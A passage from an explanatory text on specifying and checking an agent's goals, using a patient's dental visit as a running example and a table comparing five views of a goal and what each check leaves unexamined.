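- *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example histories with its test formulas. A designer could likewise show the patient "go, drill" and "go, wait, drill" and ask whether both are acceptable.

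Showing the patient what would happen is the most likely of these to reveal a wish that the goal leaves out. A patient who reads "the tooth will eventually be filled" may agree without thinking about pain, but would probably object to a history that ends with a filled tooth and pain.

### The checks side by side

The table compares the five views, using "go, drill" as the plan or behaviour to check.

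| View of a goal | What the designer writes | What the checker computes | Result for "go, drill" | What a pass leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposition to be made true | A formula and a description of the actions | Whether the formula holds when the plan is simulated | Passes for {*filled*} and for {*pain*} | Effects the formula omits, and errors in the description |
| A desire | All-else-equal preferences and a list of attributes | Whether the agent could reach an outcome it prefers | Passes, but so does staying at home | How strong the preferences are, and whether the patient really has them |
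| What holds in chosen worlds (a GOAL program) | Beliefs, goals, rules and a description of the actions | Whether every fair run ends with the agent believing it has succeeded | The patient will believe the tooth is filled | Whether that belief is true, and whether the goal was the right one |
| A place in a plan | The purpose of each step | Whether each step can serve its purpose and contributes to the final goal | Both steps contribute to the filling | Whether the agent acts for those purposes, and why it has the final goal |
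| An ascription that explains behaviour | Candidate goals and test situations | Which candidates predict what the agent does | Fits a filling and pain equally well | Goals not on the list, and situations not tested |
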